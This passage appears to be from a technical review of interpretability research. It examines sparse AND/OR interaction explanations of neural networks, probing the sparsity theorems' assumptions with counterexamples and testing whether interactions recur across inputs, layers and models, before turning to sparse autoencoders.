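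It also does not show how many interactions the network has. Ren and colleagues divide the strengths by their average over all orders, because a network's outputs grow during training, which makes the raw strengths hard to compare. After this step, a network with 20 salient interactions and one with 500 can look identical. To learn whether training makes interactions sparser, researchers would need to count the salient ones at each stage, using the same variables and threshold.

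Ren and colleagues explain the second phase with a simplified model of learning. They treat the interactions of the fully trained network as targets, and assume that noise in the network's parameters makes each interaction unreliable. The noise has a variance of 2^|T|σ² for an interaction T, as in the calculation for noisy outputs, and σ² falls as training proceeds. At each stage, the model chooses the interaction values w that minimize

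(average squared error over all masks) + σ² · Σ 2^|T| · w_T².

The second term penalizes high-order interactions. An interaction of ten variables receives 512 times the penalty of a single-variable interaction with the same value. It also reduces the error less, because it affects only the one mask out of 1,024 in which all ten variables are present.

A simple case shows how the two phases could follow from this. Suppose the final network has only one interaction, of order k, and we fit only that one. In the model, the interaction then reaches a fraction 1/(1 + 4^k σ²) of its final value. When σ² is 0.001, an interaction of two variables reaches 98 percent of its final value, one of five variables 49 percent, and one of eight variables less than 2 percent. When σ² falls to 0.00001, the interaction of eight variables reaches 60 percent. As σ² falls, low-order interactions therefore approach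 their final values before high-order ones. Ren and colleagues interpret the first phase as the removal of the random initial interactions, which brings the network to the solution for large σ².

The curves from this model match the measured ones well, but the model takes its targets from the network at the end of training, and the researchers choose σ² at each stage to give the best match. The model therefore explains the order in which a network acquires its final interactions but can't predict how many there will be.

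The two phases also make it harder to treat dense interactions as noise. An untrained network has learned nothing about its task, so its initial interactions are irrelevant to that task. The complex interactions that appear during overfitting, however, help the network fit its training examples. Evidence on how interactions of different orders generalize suggests that they may be useless for new data. They still contribute to the network's outputs, so a faithful explanation of an overfitted network would have to include them.

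### Fine-tuning language models

*Reconciling Contradictory Views on the Effectiveness of SFT in LLMs* describes a shorter version of the same progression during supervised fine-tuning, which continues training a finished language model on example answers. Zhang's group fine-tuned Qwen, Llama and Gemma models with 3 to 8 billion parameters on datasets of emotions, legal reasoning and general instructions. They sorted the interactions at each stage into ones present since the start, ones that had disappeared and new ones.

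Most of the interactions that disappeared were high-order. About half raised the score of the target answer and the rest lowered it, so their effects largely cancelled. They disappeared very early, in some cases within about the first 1,000 training steps. The interactions that remained tended to be low-order and to raise the score. Further training mainly added complex interactions that also cancelled one another, while the gap between training and test error widened. The researchers suggest using interactions to decide when to stop fine-tuning.

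Part of this turnover may come from the method. An interaction that falls just below the threshold and later rises above it again counts as new, although it was present at the start. Two searches for sparse interactions on the same network can also return quite different lists. Repeating the search on an unchanged model would show how many interactions seem to appear and disappear without any learning.

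## Under what conditions must interactions be sparse?

Experiments can show that the tested networks use few interactions, but not that they had to. Ren, Gao and colleagues tried to prove that interactions must be sparse under certain conditions. Their theorem limits the number of salient AND interactions for a single input if the network's output responds to masking in a sufficiently regular way. The proof uses only the network's outputs on masked inputs, so the theorem applies to any architecture that meets this condition.

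### Three assumptions

Ren, Gao and colleagues define u(S) = v(S) − v(∅), the change in output from the fully masked input when the variables in S are visible. They write ū(k) for the average of u(S) over all sets S with k visible variables, so ū(0) is 0 and ū(n) is the total change in output from the fully masked input to the intact one.

The order limit requires every interaction among more than M variables to be exactly zero, where M is smaller than n. The researchers consider this reasonable because an AND of 100 variables would vanish if any one of them were masked, and such a fragile pattern would normally indicate overfitting. The limit also holds if all derivatives of the output above order M are zero. The output is then a polynomial whose terms each contain at most M variables, and an interaction can be non-zero only if some term contains all of its variables.

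Monotonicity requires that the average output ū(k) never fall as the number of visible variables, k, rises. Individual variables may still lower the output or have no effect, because the condition applies only to the average. The researchers' example is the function x₁x₂x₃ + x₁x₂ + x₂x₃ + x₂ + x₃ of five variables that are each 0 or 1. Here x₄ and x₅ have no effect, but the average still rises from 0.4 with one visible variable to 1, 1.9, 3.2 and then 5 with all five.

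The polynomial limit restricts how far the average output may fall under masking. For every k′ ≤ k,

ū(k′) ≥ (k′/k)^p · ū(k),

where p is a positive constant. If p is 1, an input with half its variables visible must keep at least half of the full output on average. If p is 1.5, it must keep 35 percent, and if p is 10, only 0.1 percent. The "green hand" sentence needs a p of about 2.5, because the average output is only 0.18 with one visible word but 1.03 with two. The theorem sets no maximum for p, but its bound becomes weaker as p grows.

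### From average outputs to a count

The proof connects these averages to the interactions. Let A(j) be the sum of all interaction values of order j. If k of the n variables are visible, chosen at random, the probability that a particular set of j variables is entirely visible is C(k, j)/C(n, j), where C(n, j) is the number of ways to choose j variables from n. Universal matching then gives

ū(k) = Σ A(j) · C(k, j)/C(n, j), summed over j from 1 to k.

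In the "green hand" example, A(1) is 0.55, A(2) is 2.0 and A(3) is 0. With two words visible, each word appears in two thirds of the masks and each pair in one third. The formula gives 0.55 × 2/3 + 2.0 × 1/3 = 1.03, which matches the average of 0.25, 0.35 and 2.5.

Monotonicity and the polynomial limit keep every average between 0 and k^p · ū(1). The order limit leaves only M unknown sums, A(1) to A(M). Ren, Gao and colleagues show that the equations for n, n − 1 and so on down to n − M visible variables together determine all M sums. Since the averages are limited, the sums are too. They express the limit on each sum as roughly n^(p+δ) · ū(1), where δ is a correction that depends on the network.

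A small sum doesn't yet mean few interactions, because positive and negative values may cancel. The proof therefore uses η, the sum A(j) divided by the sum of the absolute values of the same interactions. An η of 1 means that nothing cancels, and an η near 0 means that nearly everything does. Every salient interaction has an absolute value of at least the threshold τ, so the number of salient interactions of order j is at most

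|A(j)| / (τ|η|).

Suppose the positive interactions of one order add up to 13 and the negative ones to −7. Then A is 6, the absolute values add up to 20, and η is 6/20 = 0.3. With a threshold of 0.1, at most 6/(0.1 × 0.3) = 200 interactions can be salient. If these are interactions of five variables out of ten, only 252 exist, so the bound rules out little. With 20 variables there are 15,504, and 200 would be 1.3 percent of them. The theorem is therefore most useful for inputs with many variables, provided A and η don't change too much as n grows.

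### Checks on language models

Ren, Gao and colleagues tested the assumptions on three language models with 1.3 to 7 billion parameters. They used sentences from SQuAD, a reading comprehension dataset, and treated ten meaningful words in each sentence as the variables. They also compared the bound with the actual count for these models and for a small network trained on data about television news.

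| | OPT-1.3B | LLaMA-7B | Aquila-7B | Small network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inputs with monotone averages | 89.9% | 84.5% | 87.5% | not reported |
| Salient interactions, monotone inputs | 29.1 | 50.7 | 30.2 | not reported |
| Salient interactions, other inputs | 42.7 | 79.7 | 65.9 | not reported |
| Salient interactions up to order 9 | 28.7 | 50.5 | 30.1 | 54.4 |
| Upper bound | 197.8 | 293.2 | 184.2 | 229.1 |

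The counts are averages per input, out of 1,024 possible interactions. The exponent p was about 0.9 to 1.5 for the language models, so their outputs fell fairly gradually as words were removed.

The researchers measured the share of monotone inputs only on selected sentences. Before testing, they discarded sentences where showing all ten words raised the log odds by less than 1, 2 or 3, depending on the model. The output is probably more likely to dip along the way when it ends about where it started, so the share among all sentences may be lower.

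The inputs that broke monotonicity had about 1.5 to 2.2 times as many salient interactions as the others, but still only 4 to 8 percent of the possible interactions were salient. Ren, Gao and colleagues suggest that the models were not fully trained on such varied sentences. The theorem can't explain why interactions are sparse on these inputs, and whatever does explain it may also contribute to sparsity on the monotone ones. One possible cause is the search the researchers ran before counting, which removes small noise from the outputs.

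The bounds are four to seven times as high as the actual counts, but this comparison is a weaker test than it seems, because no network can exceed the bound, whether or not it meets the assumptions. By the definition of η, |A|/|η| is the sum of the absolute values of the interactions, so the bound is this total strength divided by the threshold. A hundred interactions with strengths of at least 0.1, for example, must have a total strength of at least 10. In the "green hand" example, the total strength is 2.55 and the threshold is 0.1, so the bound allows 25 interactions, although only seven non-empty sets exist.

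For the language models, the threshold was 5 percent of the largest interaction, so an average bound of 198 means that the total strength was about ten times the largest interaction. This is a reasonable measure of sparsity, but it describes interactions that the researchers had already computed.

Elsewhere in the paper, they write that their theory guarantees sparsity "without a need of actually computing the interactions", but this is true of only part of the theory. They point out that a researcher can estimate the averages, and hence monotonicity and p, from a random sample of masks of each size. With 50 masks per size, an input of 100 words would take about 5,000 runs. But η depends on the absolute value of every interaction, so a researcher can't estimate it this way.

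### How much the order limit assumes

In these comparisons, Ren, Gao and colleagues set M to 9 for inputs of ten variables. The order limit then excludes only one of the 1,024 interactions, the one among all ten variables, so it is a very weak assumption.

A low limit M is a strong assumption. If M were 3, an input of ten variables could have at most 175 non-empty interactions, and an input of 100 variables at most 166,750, a negligible share of the roughly 10^30 possible sets. Interactions would be sparse by that standard even if the other two assumptions failed. The theorem is therefore most interesting when M is high and sparsity depends on the assumptions about averages.

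But conditions on the average outputs don't always guarantee sparse interactions. Suppose the output depends only on how many of ten variables are visible, and is 0, 1, 2, 3, 4, 5.1, 6.12, 7, 8, 9 and 10 as that number rises from zero to ten. This is a straight line with a slight bump at five and six. The output always rises, p is about 1.09, and the interaction among all ten variables is exactly zero, so all three assumptions hold with M = 9. Yet 395 of the 1,024 interactions have magnitudes above 5 percent of the largest. Interactions of the same order don't cancel in this example, because they all have the same value.

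These interactions are large because the average interaction of order j equals

Σ (−1)^(j − i) · C(j, i) · ū(i), summed over i from 0 to j.

For high orders, the numbers C(j, i) are large, so a bump of 0.1 in the averages produces interactions as large as 2.52. The theorem accounts for this effect with the correction δ. The upper limit on δ has a weighted sum of terms from different orders in its denominator. These terms can nearly cancel, so δ has no fixed maximum. The bound remains true but can be too high to exclude anything.

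The group's noise removal would probably hide this problem. Its limit of 4 percent of the total change is 0.4 in this example, which is more than enough to restore a straight line with ten interactions. The evidence for the order limit has the same weakness. Ren, Gao and colleagues show that high-order interactions in the three language models are close to zero, but only after removing noise and searching for the sparsest mixture of ANDs and ORs. Removing noise affects high-order interactions most.

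### When interactions cancel

The three assumptions concern average outputs, which depend only on the sums A(j), so interactions that cancel within an order don't affect whether they hold. Suppose that each of ten variables adds 1 to the output, and that half of the sets in each order from three to seven have an interaction of +0.2 and the other half −0.2. Every A(j) above order one is zero, so the averages are 0, 1, 2 and so on up to 10. All three assumptions hold, with p at 1 and M at 7, but 922 of the 1,024 interactions are salient at the 5 percent threshold.

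The theorem's bound depends on η, which is 0 here for orders three to seven, so the theorem gives no bound in this case. Ren, Gao and colleagues discuss near-cancellation separately and argue that the count remains far below the number of possible interactions unless η is exponentially small.

However, noise can make η exponentially small. If N interactions have the same size and random signs, |η| is typically about 0.8/√N. That is 0.05 for the 252 sets of five among ten variables, and 0.002 for the 184,756 sets of ten among 20. Requiring η not to be tiny is therefore a fourth assumption, and it excludes the networks that critics of a sparse explanation would worry about. The high-order interactions that disappeared early in the group's fine-tuning experiments also largely cancelled each other out, so the assumption may be weakest for complex interactions.

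The researchers' summary of the theorem includes the condition that η is not extremely small, but they tend to omit this condition when they cite the result. In their paper on training dynamics, Ren, Zhang and colleagues restate the bound without η, as growing like n^ξ/τ, with ξ usually between 1.9 and 2.2. For ten variables, n^ξ is between about 80 and 160, but the formula omits a constant factor, so it gives no actual maximum. *Reconciling Contradictory Views on the Effectiveness of SFT in LLMs* describes the three assumptions as sufficient for sparsity, but the example of cancelling interactions contradicts this.

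### Extending the proof to OR interactions

The original theorem covers only AND interactions. *Layerwise Change of Knowledge in Neural Networks* concludes from the symmetry between the AND and OR formulas that the proof also shows that OR interactions are sparse.

The algebra carries over, but "masked" and "unmasked" must also change places in the assumptions. The polynomial limit then applies to the output that a network loses as variables are masked. Masking one variable out of ten must reduce the output, on average, by at least 10 percent of the reduction from masking all ten if p is 1, and by at least 3 percent of it if p is 1.5. A network that recognizes a dog equally well with any one patch hidden would fail this condition for every p. Yet the researchers justified the original assumption by arguing that a good network should cope with partly hidden inputs.

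*Evaluating and Explaining Prompt Sensitivity of LLMs Using Interactions* (2026) applies the theorem to outputs that researchers have split into an AND part and an OR part. It cites the 2024 result as proof that, under "three common conditions", a small number of interactions can approximate each part. This follows only if each part meets the conditions separately. Ren, Gao and colleagues checked the conditions on the network's whole output, and a part that the search has adjusted to make interactions sparse need not rise or fall as the whole output does.

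### The 2026 revision

In 2026, the group replaced the three assumptions with two criteria and included OR interactions from the start. It sets the output on the fully masked input to 0 and scales the output on the intact input to below 1. Monotonicity now requires the average output v̄(k) to rise with every additional visible variable. Smoothness requires

|v̄(i+2) − 2v̄(i+1) + v̄(i)| ≤ C/n

for every i from 0 to n − 2, where C is a constant. In other words, the average gain from showing one more variable can't change abruptly. On a straight line, the gain never changes. For an AND of all ten variables, it is 0 for the first nine and 1 for the last, so C would have to be at least 10.

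The revision drops both the order limit and the polynomial limit. This removes an oddity of the older theorem, which didn't cover a network with just one AND interaction between two variables. Such a network's average output is 0 with one variable visible and positive with two, so no value of p satisfies the polynomial limit. The network easily meets the smoothness criterion, with C at about 0.22 for ten variables. It fails the new monotonicity criterion only because its average output is the same with zero variables visible as with one, and a slight positive effect from any single variable would make the second average larger.

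The new upper bound on the number of salient interactions is

M/(ηε).

Here ε is both the error allowed on each masked output and the threshold for salience. M is now the smallest possible total of the absolute values of the order sums, counting both ANDs and ORs, in any description whose average outputs stay within ε of the network's. It no longer refers to the order limit. η is again the share that survives cancellation, but calculated over all orders together. If M is 1.2, η is 0.5 and ε is 0.02, at most 120 interactions can be salient.

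The tolerance solves the problem of the bumpy line. After scaling, a straight line stays within 0.012 of the averages, so M is at most 1 when ε is 0.02. But the bound can't become very small, because all interactions are active on the intact input and must add up to the network's output on that input, within the tolerance. If ε is 2 percent of that output, the bound is at least 49, even for a network with a single interaction.

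The basic inequality holds because the count times ε can't exceed the total strength of the interactions. It doesn't involve the two criteria, which matter only if they keep M small. The group tested whether they do by sampling. For given values of n, C and ε, it drew 10,000 average curves at random from those that meet both criteria, calculated M for each, and reported the 95th percentile. One curve in 20 therefore had a larger M, and trained networks may produce different curves from a uniform random sample. The percentile shows what is typical of the sample but doesn't guarantee a limit on M, as a maximum over all permitted curves would.

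The group reports that most inputs met both criteria across its image classifiers, its language models and PointNet, and that the measured η was not extremely small. This supports the bound for the networks it tested, but the group measured η after extracting the interactions. The search for interactions minimizes their individual strengths, so the order sums it returns may exceed M. In that case, the bound follows directly only if one calculates η relative to M instead of the larger sums.

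### The task and the network's internals

Ren, Gao and colleagues conclude from their theorem that sparse interactions come from the task, not from a network's architecture or from sparse parameters or intermediate features. If a task requires smooth responses to partly hidden inputs, a well-trained network will usually have sparse interactions.

Some of their experiments fit this view. They found relatively sparse interactions in LSTMs, older language networks that read words in sequence, trained to judge sentiment and grammatical acceptability. Interactions also stayed sparse for handwritten digits when they enlarged the masked regions from 3 × 3 to 7 × 7 pixels. Their parity network had a high p, so an ordinary small network can violate the polynomial limit when the task depends on every variable.

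Architecture may still matter even though the proof doesn't mention it. The theorem assumes that a network's outputs behave regularly under masking, and architecture, training and the choice of baseline may all affect whether they do. Training clearly matters, since Ren, Zhang and colleagues found mostly medium-order interactions in networks with random weights, even though the intended task was the same. The three language models also had different average counts on sentences from the same collection, although the filter may have kept different sentences for each.

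It is also unclear what the task requires of a language model. Developers train these models to predict the next word of ordinary text, not of text in which a fixed embedding replaces ten key words. A model may respond smoothly to such masks even if its task does not require it. To separate the causes, researchers could train several architectures on the same tasks, including some that depend on every variable, and compare the counts using the same masks and thresholds.

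If interactions are sparse mainly because of the task, their sparsity is weak evidence that a network has clean internals. A network could spread every pattern over thousands of neurons, each also involved in hundreds of unrelated patterns, and still respond smoothly to masking. Conversely, a network could compute the parity of ten variables and store the answer in a single neuron. That internal feature would be as sparse as possible, but the AND interactions of all 1,023 non-empty sets of variables would be non-zero.

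The theorem also does not directly support the sparsity requirement that Chen, Cheng and colleagues adopted for image generators. It concerns a score that should rise as more of the input becomes visible, but there is no reason to expect a coordinate of an intermediate feature to rise rather than fall.

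## Do sparse interactions recur across inputs, layers and networks?

The theorems on sparsity apply to one input and one network at a time. A network could satisfy them by using 30 interactions for one picture of a motorbike and a completely different 30 for the next. Both lists would be short, but they might be only compact descriptions of noise. Li and Zhang therefore also require that most interactions found in one input recur in other inputs of the same category, and that different networks trained for the same task learn similar interactions. Zhang co-authored every paper whose results this section reports, so these results aren't independent checks on his group's work.

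### The dictionary test

To measure recurrence across inputs, the group counts how often each interaction is salient within a category and puts the most frequent ones into a "dictionary". It then calculates the share of each input's salient interactions that the dictionary contains, and averages these shares.

Zhang and colleagues tested a ResNet-50 image classifier on 50 CelebA faces with eyeglasses, and PointNet on 100 motorbikes from ShapeNet, a collection of three-dimensional shapes. They marked nine parts of each face (such as the left eye, nose and chin) and nine of each motorbike. A dictionary of 100 interactions covered 83.0 percent of the salient ones for faces and 68.7 percent for motorbikes. In earlier tests of small networks, Li and Zhang usually found that 30 to 100 interactions covered more than 60 to 80 percent.

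Nine variables have 511 non-empty subsets, so there are 1,022 possible AND and OR interactions. A dictionary of 100 chosen at random would cover about 10 percent. But the group's procedure builds and tests the dictionary on the same inputs, so the most frequent interactions it picks include some that are frequent only by chance. The table shows how much the 100 most frequent would cover if every input had 20 salient interactions chosen at random.

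| | Faces | Motorbikes |
|---|---|---|
| Number of inputs | 50 | 100 |
| Coverage reported | 83.0% | 68.7% |
| Coverage by a random dictionary | 10% | 10% |
| Coverage by the 100 most frequent, if each input had 20 random interactions | about 30% | about 23% |

The reported figures are far above both chance levels, so the lists clearly don't change at random from one input to the next. But interactions could still recur simply because so few interactions of one or two variables are possible. Nine variables have only nine single-variable sets and 36 pairs, which make 90 interactions when ANDs and ORs are counted separately, so a dictionary of 100 can hold them all. If 83 percent of a face's salient interactions involved one or two parts, that dictionary would cover 83 percent even if every face used different pairs. Researchers could rule this out by comparing coverage with chance separately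 for each order, on inputs not used to build the dictionary.

The test also requires variables that correspond across inputs. Every face has a left eye, but the third word of one sentence has no counterpart in the next. The evidence of recurrence across inputs therefore comes from faces, shapes, digits and tabular data, not from the language models. For tic-tac-toe, Li and Zhang used only positions with the same winning line. This is reasonable because a different line would require a different interaction, but it means they chose inputs already known to share a pattern.

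### Consistent effects within a class

An interaction could recur in many inputs and raise the score in half of them while lowering it in the other half. Li and Zhang therefore check the direction of its effect. For the inputs in one category where an interaction is salient, let m⁺ be the number where it raises the score of that category and m⁻ the number where it lowers it. Its "discrimination power" is

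β = max(m⁺, m⁻) / (m⁺ + m⁻).

If an interaction is salient in 40 faces and raises the score in 34 of them, β is 34/40 = 0.85. The average β over all interactions, with more weight given to those that are salient more often, was usually above 0.8.

This measure can't fall below 0.5, and it is always 1 for an interaction that is salient in only one input. If the signs were random, it would average 0.75 for an interaction found in two or three inputs, 0.62 for 10 and 0.56 for 40. An average of 0.8 is therefore good evidence of consistency for frequent interactions but weak evidence for rare ones.

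The name "discrimination power" is too strong for what the formula measures, because the calculation includes only inputs from one category. Suppose a nose and mouth together raise the eyeglasses score of every face, with or without glasses. This interaction would have a β of 1 but wouldn't help the network tell the two groups apart. A test of discrimination would have to compare an interaction's effects in both groups.

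### When recurrence fails

A test of recurrence is useful only if some networks fail it, and the networks that Li and Zhang trained on partly random labels did. The interactions in these networks became less transferable and less consistent in direction. Li and Zhang suggest that the networks had to memorize the wrongly labelled examples one by one, because these examples had few features in common.

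Corrupting the inputs gave similar results. Each input x was replaced with (1 − δ)x + δε, where ε is Gaussian noise with the same variance as each coordinate of x, so the signal and the noise are equally strong when δ is 0.5. Transfer and consistency both declined as δ increased. These experiments cover only one dataset and one type of network, but they show that the measures respond to a loss of regular structure.

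Li and Zhang's third extreme case is the classifier that could recognize birds by their blue colour. They count it as a failure because the network hardly used combinations of patches, which is different from a failure to transfer. If every bird is blue, an interaction for a single blue patch may recur across birds and always raise the score. Recurrence can therefore help to rule out noise, but not a shortcut that works throughout the dataset.

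### Agreement between networks

Li and Zhang also compared networks trained for the same task, some with the same architecture but different starting weights and others with different architectures. They measured what share of one network's salient interactions were also salient in the other. They kept the second network's salience threshold at 5 percent of its largest interaction and raised the first network's from 5 to 30 percent, and the share rose from about 0.5 to 0.95. For random sets of the same size, it was usually below 0.05.

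Strong interactions were thus more likely to recur than weak ones. However, the random sets came from all orders, so the comparison is lenient here too. Ten variables have 55 sets of one or two members. If two networks each had 40 salient interactions drawn at random from these 55 sets, they would share 73 percent of them on average.

Before comparing networks, researchers also need to know how consistent the method's results are from one run to the next. When Chen, Lou and colleagues ran the search twice on BERT, the overlap of 21 percent was the highest of four results. The lowest was 10.9 percent, for AND interactions in the smaller of two BERT models. Two random lists of 100 sets, drawn from the 1,024 possible with ten variables, would overlap by about 10 percent. Lists this long probably include many weak interactions, which are the least likely to recur, but an overlap of 10.9 percent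 is still hardly better than chance.

Chen and colleagues attribute the differences to separate local minima, solutions that no small change can improve. That can't be quite right for the search as they write it, because each interaction is a linear function of the adjustments that divide the output between ANDs and ORs. The L1 norm of the interactions is therefore convex in those adjustments, and every local minimum is also a global one. The two runs must have found equally good solutions, as in the "green hand" example, or stopped before reaching the minimum. An exact linear-programming solver could show which of these happened.

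If researchers always start from an even split between ANDs and ORs, repeated runs give the same list of interactions. But this shared starting point may make different networks look more alike than they are.

### Searching for shared interactions

Chen and colleagues propose extracting the interactions of several networks together. For each set of variables, their method takes the largest absolute interaction value among the networks, and it minimizes the sum of these maxima. If one network has a strong interaction for a set, another network can have an interaction for the same set without increasing the sum, as long as it is no stronger.

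Suppose two networks both produce the "green hand" outputs. The AND-only description and the mixed description each have an L1 norm of 2.55. If both networks use the same description, the joint total is also 2.55. If they use different ones, the joint total is 2.95: 0.05 for "he", 0.2 for "green", 0.3 for "hand", 2.2 for the AND pair and 0.2 for the OR pair. The joint search therefore chooses the same description for both networks. But it could choose either one, since their totals are equal, so the agreement doesn't show whether "green" has an effect of its own.

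If the penalty counted only the maxima, a network could use many weaker interactions without increasing it, so the method adds a smaller penalty on all the interactions. It also limits how far each network's AND-OR split may differ from a common split. For one example sentence, Chen and colleagues kept the 50 strongest interactions from each of the two BERT models. The two lists shared 25 interactions with the joint search, compared with 16 with a search for sparsity alone. Two random lists of 50 from the 2,048 possibilities would share about one.

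The rise from 16 to 25 shows that there are descriptions in which the networks agree more. It is not evidence that the networks are more alike than they seemed, because the method rewards agreement. Applying the joint search to a trained network and an untrained one, or to one network's outputs and a shuffled copy, would show how much agreement the search can create by itself.

The joint descriptions were slightly less sparse than those from the ordinary search. When Chen and colleagues increased the penalty on all interactions, sharing fell while sparsity hardly changed. These results complicate the idea that the sparsest description is the most faithful, because a slightly less sparse one may have more in common with descriptions of other networks.

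### Pairs of language models

*Cross-LLM Consistency in Inference* (2026) is the largest comparison of interactions across language models. Lou, Yan and colleagues took 20 sentences from a collection of financial texts and 20 from Wikipedia, and randomly chose ten meaningful words in each sentence as the variables. The models ranged from BERT-Large to more recent ones such as Qwen3-8B and Gemma-3-12B. For each pair of models, they explained the score of a next token that both models ranked highly. They counted an interaction as shared if it appeared in both models with the same sign.

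Pairs of models shared 2 to 22 interactions per prediction, and 58 to 78 were not shared. The shared and unshared counts add up to 80 at both ends of these ranges, so Lou and colleagues apparently compared lists of about that length. Two random lists of 80 from the 2,046 possible interactions would share about three, one or two of them with matching signs. The pairs with the least overlap are therefore near chance, but those with 22 shared interactions are far above it.

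The shared interactions were stronger on average and involved fewer words. Most of them also raised the score, while the positive and negative effects of the others largely cancelled. Lou and colleagues therefore report a second measure, which compares the net effects of the two groups:

κ = |net shared effect| / (|net shared effect| + |net non-shared effect|).

Pairs of the more advanced models, including pairs from different developers, had κ values between 61 and 77 percent. Older models such as BERT-Large and Falcon-7B had lower values. Lou and colleagues suggest that advanced models may be converging on a common set of interactions.

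This measure favours the shared interactions because positive and negative effects among the others cancel before the two groups are compared. Suppose the shared interactions add 3 to the score, while the non-shared ones add 10 and subtract 9. κ is then 3/(3 + 1) = 75 percent, although the shared interactions account for only 3 of the 22 units of total strength. The non-shared effects cancel only when all the words are visible. Masking one word could remove most of the negative effects and leave the positive ones, so these interactions may be necessary to explain the masked outputs. Cancellation alone therefore doesn't justify Lou and colleagues' comparison of them to noise.

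Zhang and colleagues compared Qwen2.5-7B with a DeepSeek model based on Llama, and Phi-4 with a DeepSeek model based on Qwen. In both pairs, the models shared the largest proportion of their interaction effects at orders one and two. There were too few interactions of orders eight to ten to draw strong conclusions. Chen and colleagues also found more sharing at low orders in language models and in two image classifiers, ResNet-20 and VGG-16, that recognized the handwritten digit 3.

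### Tracking interactions through layers

Researchers can't compare two layers coordinate by coordinate, because the hundredth coordinate in one layer may have no counterpart in the next. *Layerwise Change of Knowledge in Neural Networks* solves this by training a separate linear classifier on each layer's features to perform the network's own task. The layer's output v is the log odds that this classifier gives to the correct category, after a noise adjustment of up to 4 percent of the total change under masking. The AND and OR formulas then give each layer a list of interactions over the same input variables.

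The researchers treat the salient interactions of the network's final output as targets. For each layer, they identify which targets are already present, which are missing, and which extra interactions later layers will discard. They tested VGG-11, ResNet-20 and a seven-layer network on handwritten digits from MNIST and small photographs from CIFAR-10. On average, the final output had 21.8 salient interactions per digit and 45.6 per photograph.

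In most networks, the early and middle layers gradually acquired the target interactions, along with many redundant ones that later layers removed. Neighbouring layers tended to have similar interactions. The final output can thus be sparse even when earlier layers' interactions are less so, and a middle layer with many interactions doesn't mean that the network works badly.

Similarity between neighbouring layers is weaker evidence than agreement between networks, because each layer computes its features from those of the layer before. The added classifiers also affect the result. If a layer contains the information for an interaction in a form that a linear classifier can't extract, a later layer may appear to create the interaction. A classifier may also use information that the network doesn't use. To find out whether the network relies on an interaction at some layer, researchers would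 have to alter that layer's features and observe the final output.

### Generalization to new data

Recurrence in another network might also indicate which interactions will be useful for new data. Zhang and colleagues split the training images of Tiny ImageNet, a collection of small photographs, into two halves. They trained one VGG-16 classifier, the target model, on the first half and another, the baseline model, on the second. They call an interaction in the target model generalizable if it is also salient in the baseline model and has the same sign. Because the two models had no training images in common, shared interactions can't come from memorizing the same pictures.

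More than 70 percent of the first-order interaction effect was generalizable, compared with 32.75 percent of the sixth-order effect. Overall, 42.7 percent of the positive effect and 31.6 percent of the negative effect were generalizable. These are shares of total interaction strength, so a few strong matches can count for more than many weak ones.

Zhang and colleagues conclude that low-order interactions generalize better. Their figures show this pattern, but the method would produce some decline even if the networks were equally alike at every order, partly because there are more possible sets at higher orders. Ten variables give only ten single-variable sets but 210 sets of six. If each model had eight salient single variables, at least six would be shared. If each had ten salient AND interactions of order six, chance would produce about one match in every two images, and half of those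 matches would have opposite signs. Compared with chance, 32.75 percent at order six is more surprising than 70 percent at order one.

The formula also amplifies small differences between the models' outputs, as it does noise, and most strongly at high orders. Two networks that behave almost identically could therefore differ in many high-order interactions. In the layer study, high-order interactions also varied more under slight input noise, which this amplification could help explain.

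Learning an interaction from the second half also does not guarantee that it is useful. The baseline model may have overfitted its own training images. Both halves also come from the same collection, so if most of its photographs of boats include water, both networks may learn to use water. A more direct test would remove the non-shared interactions from the explanation of each new image and check whether the sum of the remaining interactions still predicts the image's category correctly.

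Pruning, the subject of *How Does Parameter Pruning Reshape DNN Representations?*, allows another comparison, between a trained network and the same network with some parameters removed. Any interactions that remain after pruning don't depend on the removed parameters. But the pruned network inherits the rest of its weights, so its agreement with the original is weaker evidence of a common solution than agreement between networks trained separately.

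### What recurrence adds to sparsity

If a short list of interactions recurs across inputs and training runs, it is less likely to be an accident of one input or one run. Recurrence can also reveal structure when the interactions are dense. For example, two networks that computed parity perfectly would share all their dense interactions, with the same signs. Dense interactions that recur are therefore a reason to look for another vocabulary for describing the network.

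Networks that share interactions respond similarly to masking, but they may still work differently internally. Shared training data could also explain much of the agreement. Li and Zhang's networks learned each task from the same dataset, and developers of language models use overlapping public text. If many networks learn an accidental pattern in that data, the resulting interaction will recur as reliably as a meaningful one. Researchers could distinguish the two by training networks for the same task on data from different sources, such as studio and outdoor photographs of faces.

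The choice of variables also affects the measured agreement. Dividing every face into the same nine named parts creates a correspondence between faces that the network may not use. In the language-model comparisons, the words not chosen as variables are never masked, so both models read them in every version of the sentence. Lou and colleagues reduce the influence of human judgement by choosing ten words at random from the meaningful ones, but they still measure agreement only for those ten. Repeating the comparison with different words from the same sentences would show how much the agreement depends on the selection.

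## Does sparsity identify clean features in other decompositions?

Interaction values describe how a network's output responds to masking, regardless of its internal workings. Many researchers outside Zhang's group use sparsity to split a network's internal activations into readable parts. They have tested this approach on artificial data with known features and on networks that have learned nothing, two controls that would also be useful for interactions. But each line of work applies the term "sparse" to a different quantity.

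| Quantity | What researchers count | What the count describes |
|---|---|---|
| Interaction values | Sets of input variables with a salient effect | One input and its masked versions |
| Active latents | Learned directions in use at once | One layer's activation for one token, averaged over many texts |
| Edges | Connections between features in neighbouring layers | A network's behaviour over a dataset |
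| Weights | Non-zero parameters | The network itself, for every input |

None of the studies described below computed interaction values, so their experimental results bear on interactions only by analogy.

### How a sparse autoencoder works

Each layer of a language model represents each token as a list of numbers, called an activation vector. A single number in the vector often responds to several unrelated concepts. The usual explanation, called superposition, is that the network stores more concepts than the vector has numbers by giving each concept its own direction, and that only a few concepts are present at once. *Sparse but Wrong* (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, 2025) gives the example of the token "Canada", whose vector might be the sum of directions for "country", "North America", "starts with C" and "noun".

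A sparse autoencoder is a small network that tries to recover such directions. From an activation vector x, it computes

z = σ(W_enc x + b_enc) and x̂ = W_dec z + b_dec.

Each entry of z is the strength of one latent, and the matching column of W_dec is that latent's direction. The function σ sets most of the strengths to zero, so x̂ is a sum of a few directions plus a constant. The traditional training objective is to minimize

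‖x − x̂‖² + λ · (sum of the latents' strengths),

averaged over many tokens. The first term is the reconstruction loss, and the second is an L1 penalty that favours few and weak latents. Some newer versions replace the penalty with a limit. TopK keeps only the k strongest latents for each token, while BatchTopK limits the average over a batch of tokens. L0 is the average number of latents active per token.

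The latents' directions are learned in training, whereas the AND and OR functions are fixed in advance. The choice of directions is limited because the same set, called a dictionary, has to represent every text. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) trained dictionaries of 73,728 latents on 500 million tokens, which is too few latents to give each token its own. Even with this limit, requiring sparsity affects which directions training finds, and it can favour the wrong ones.

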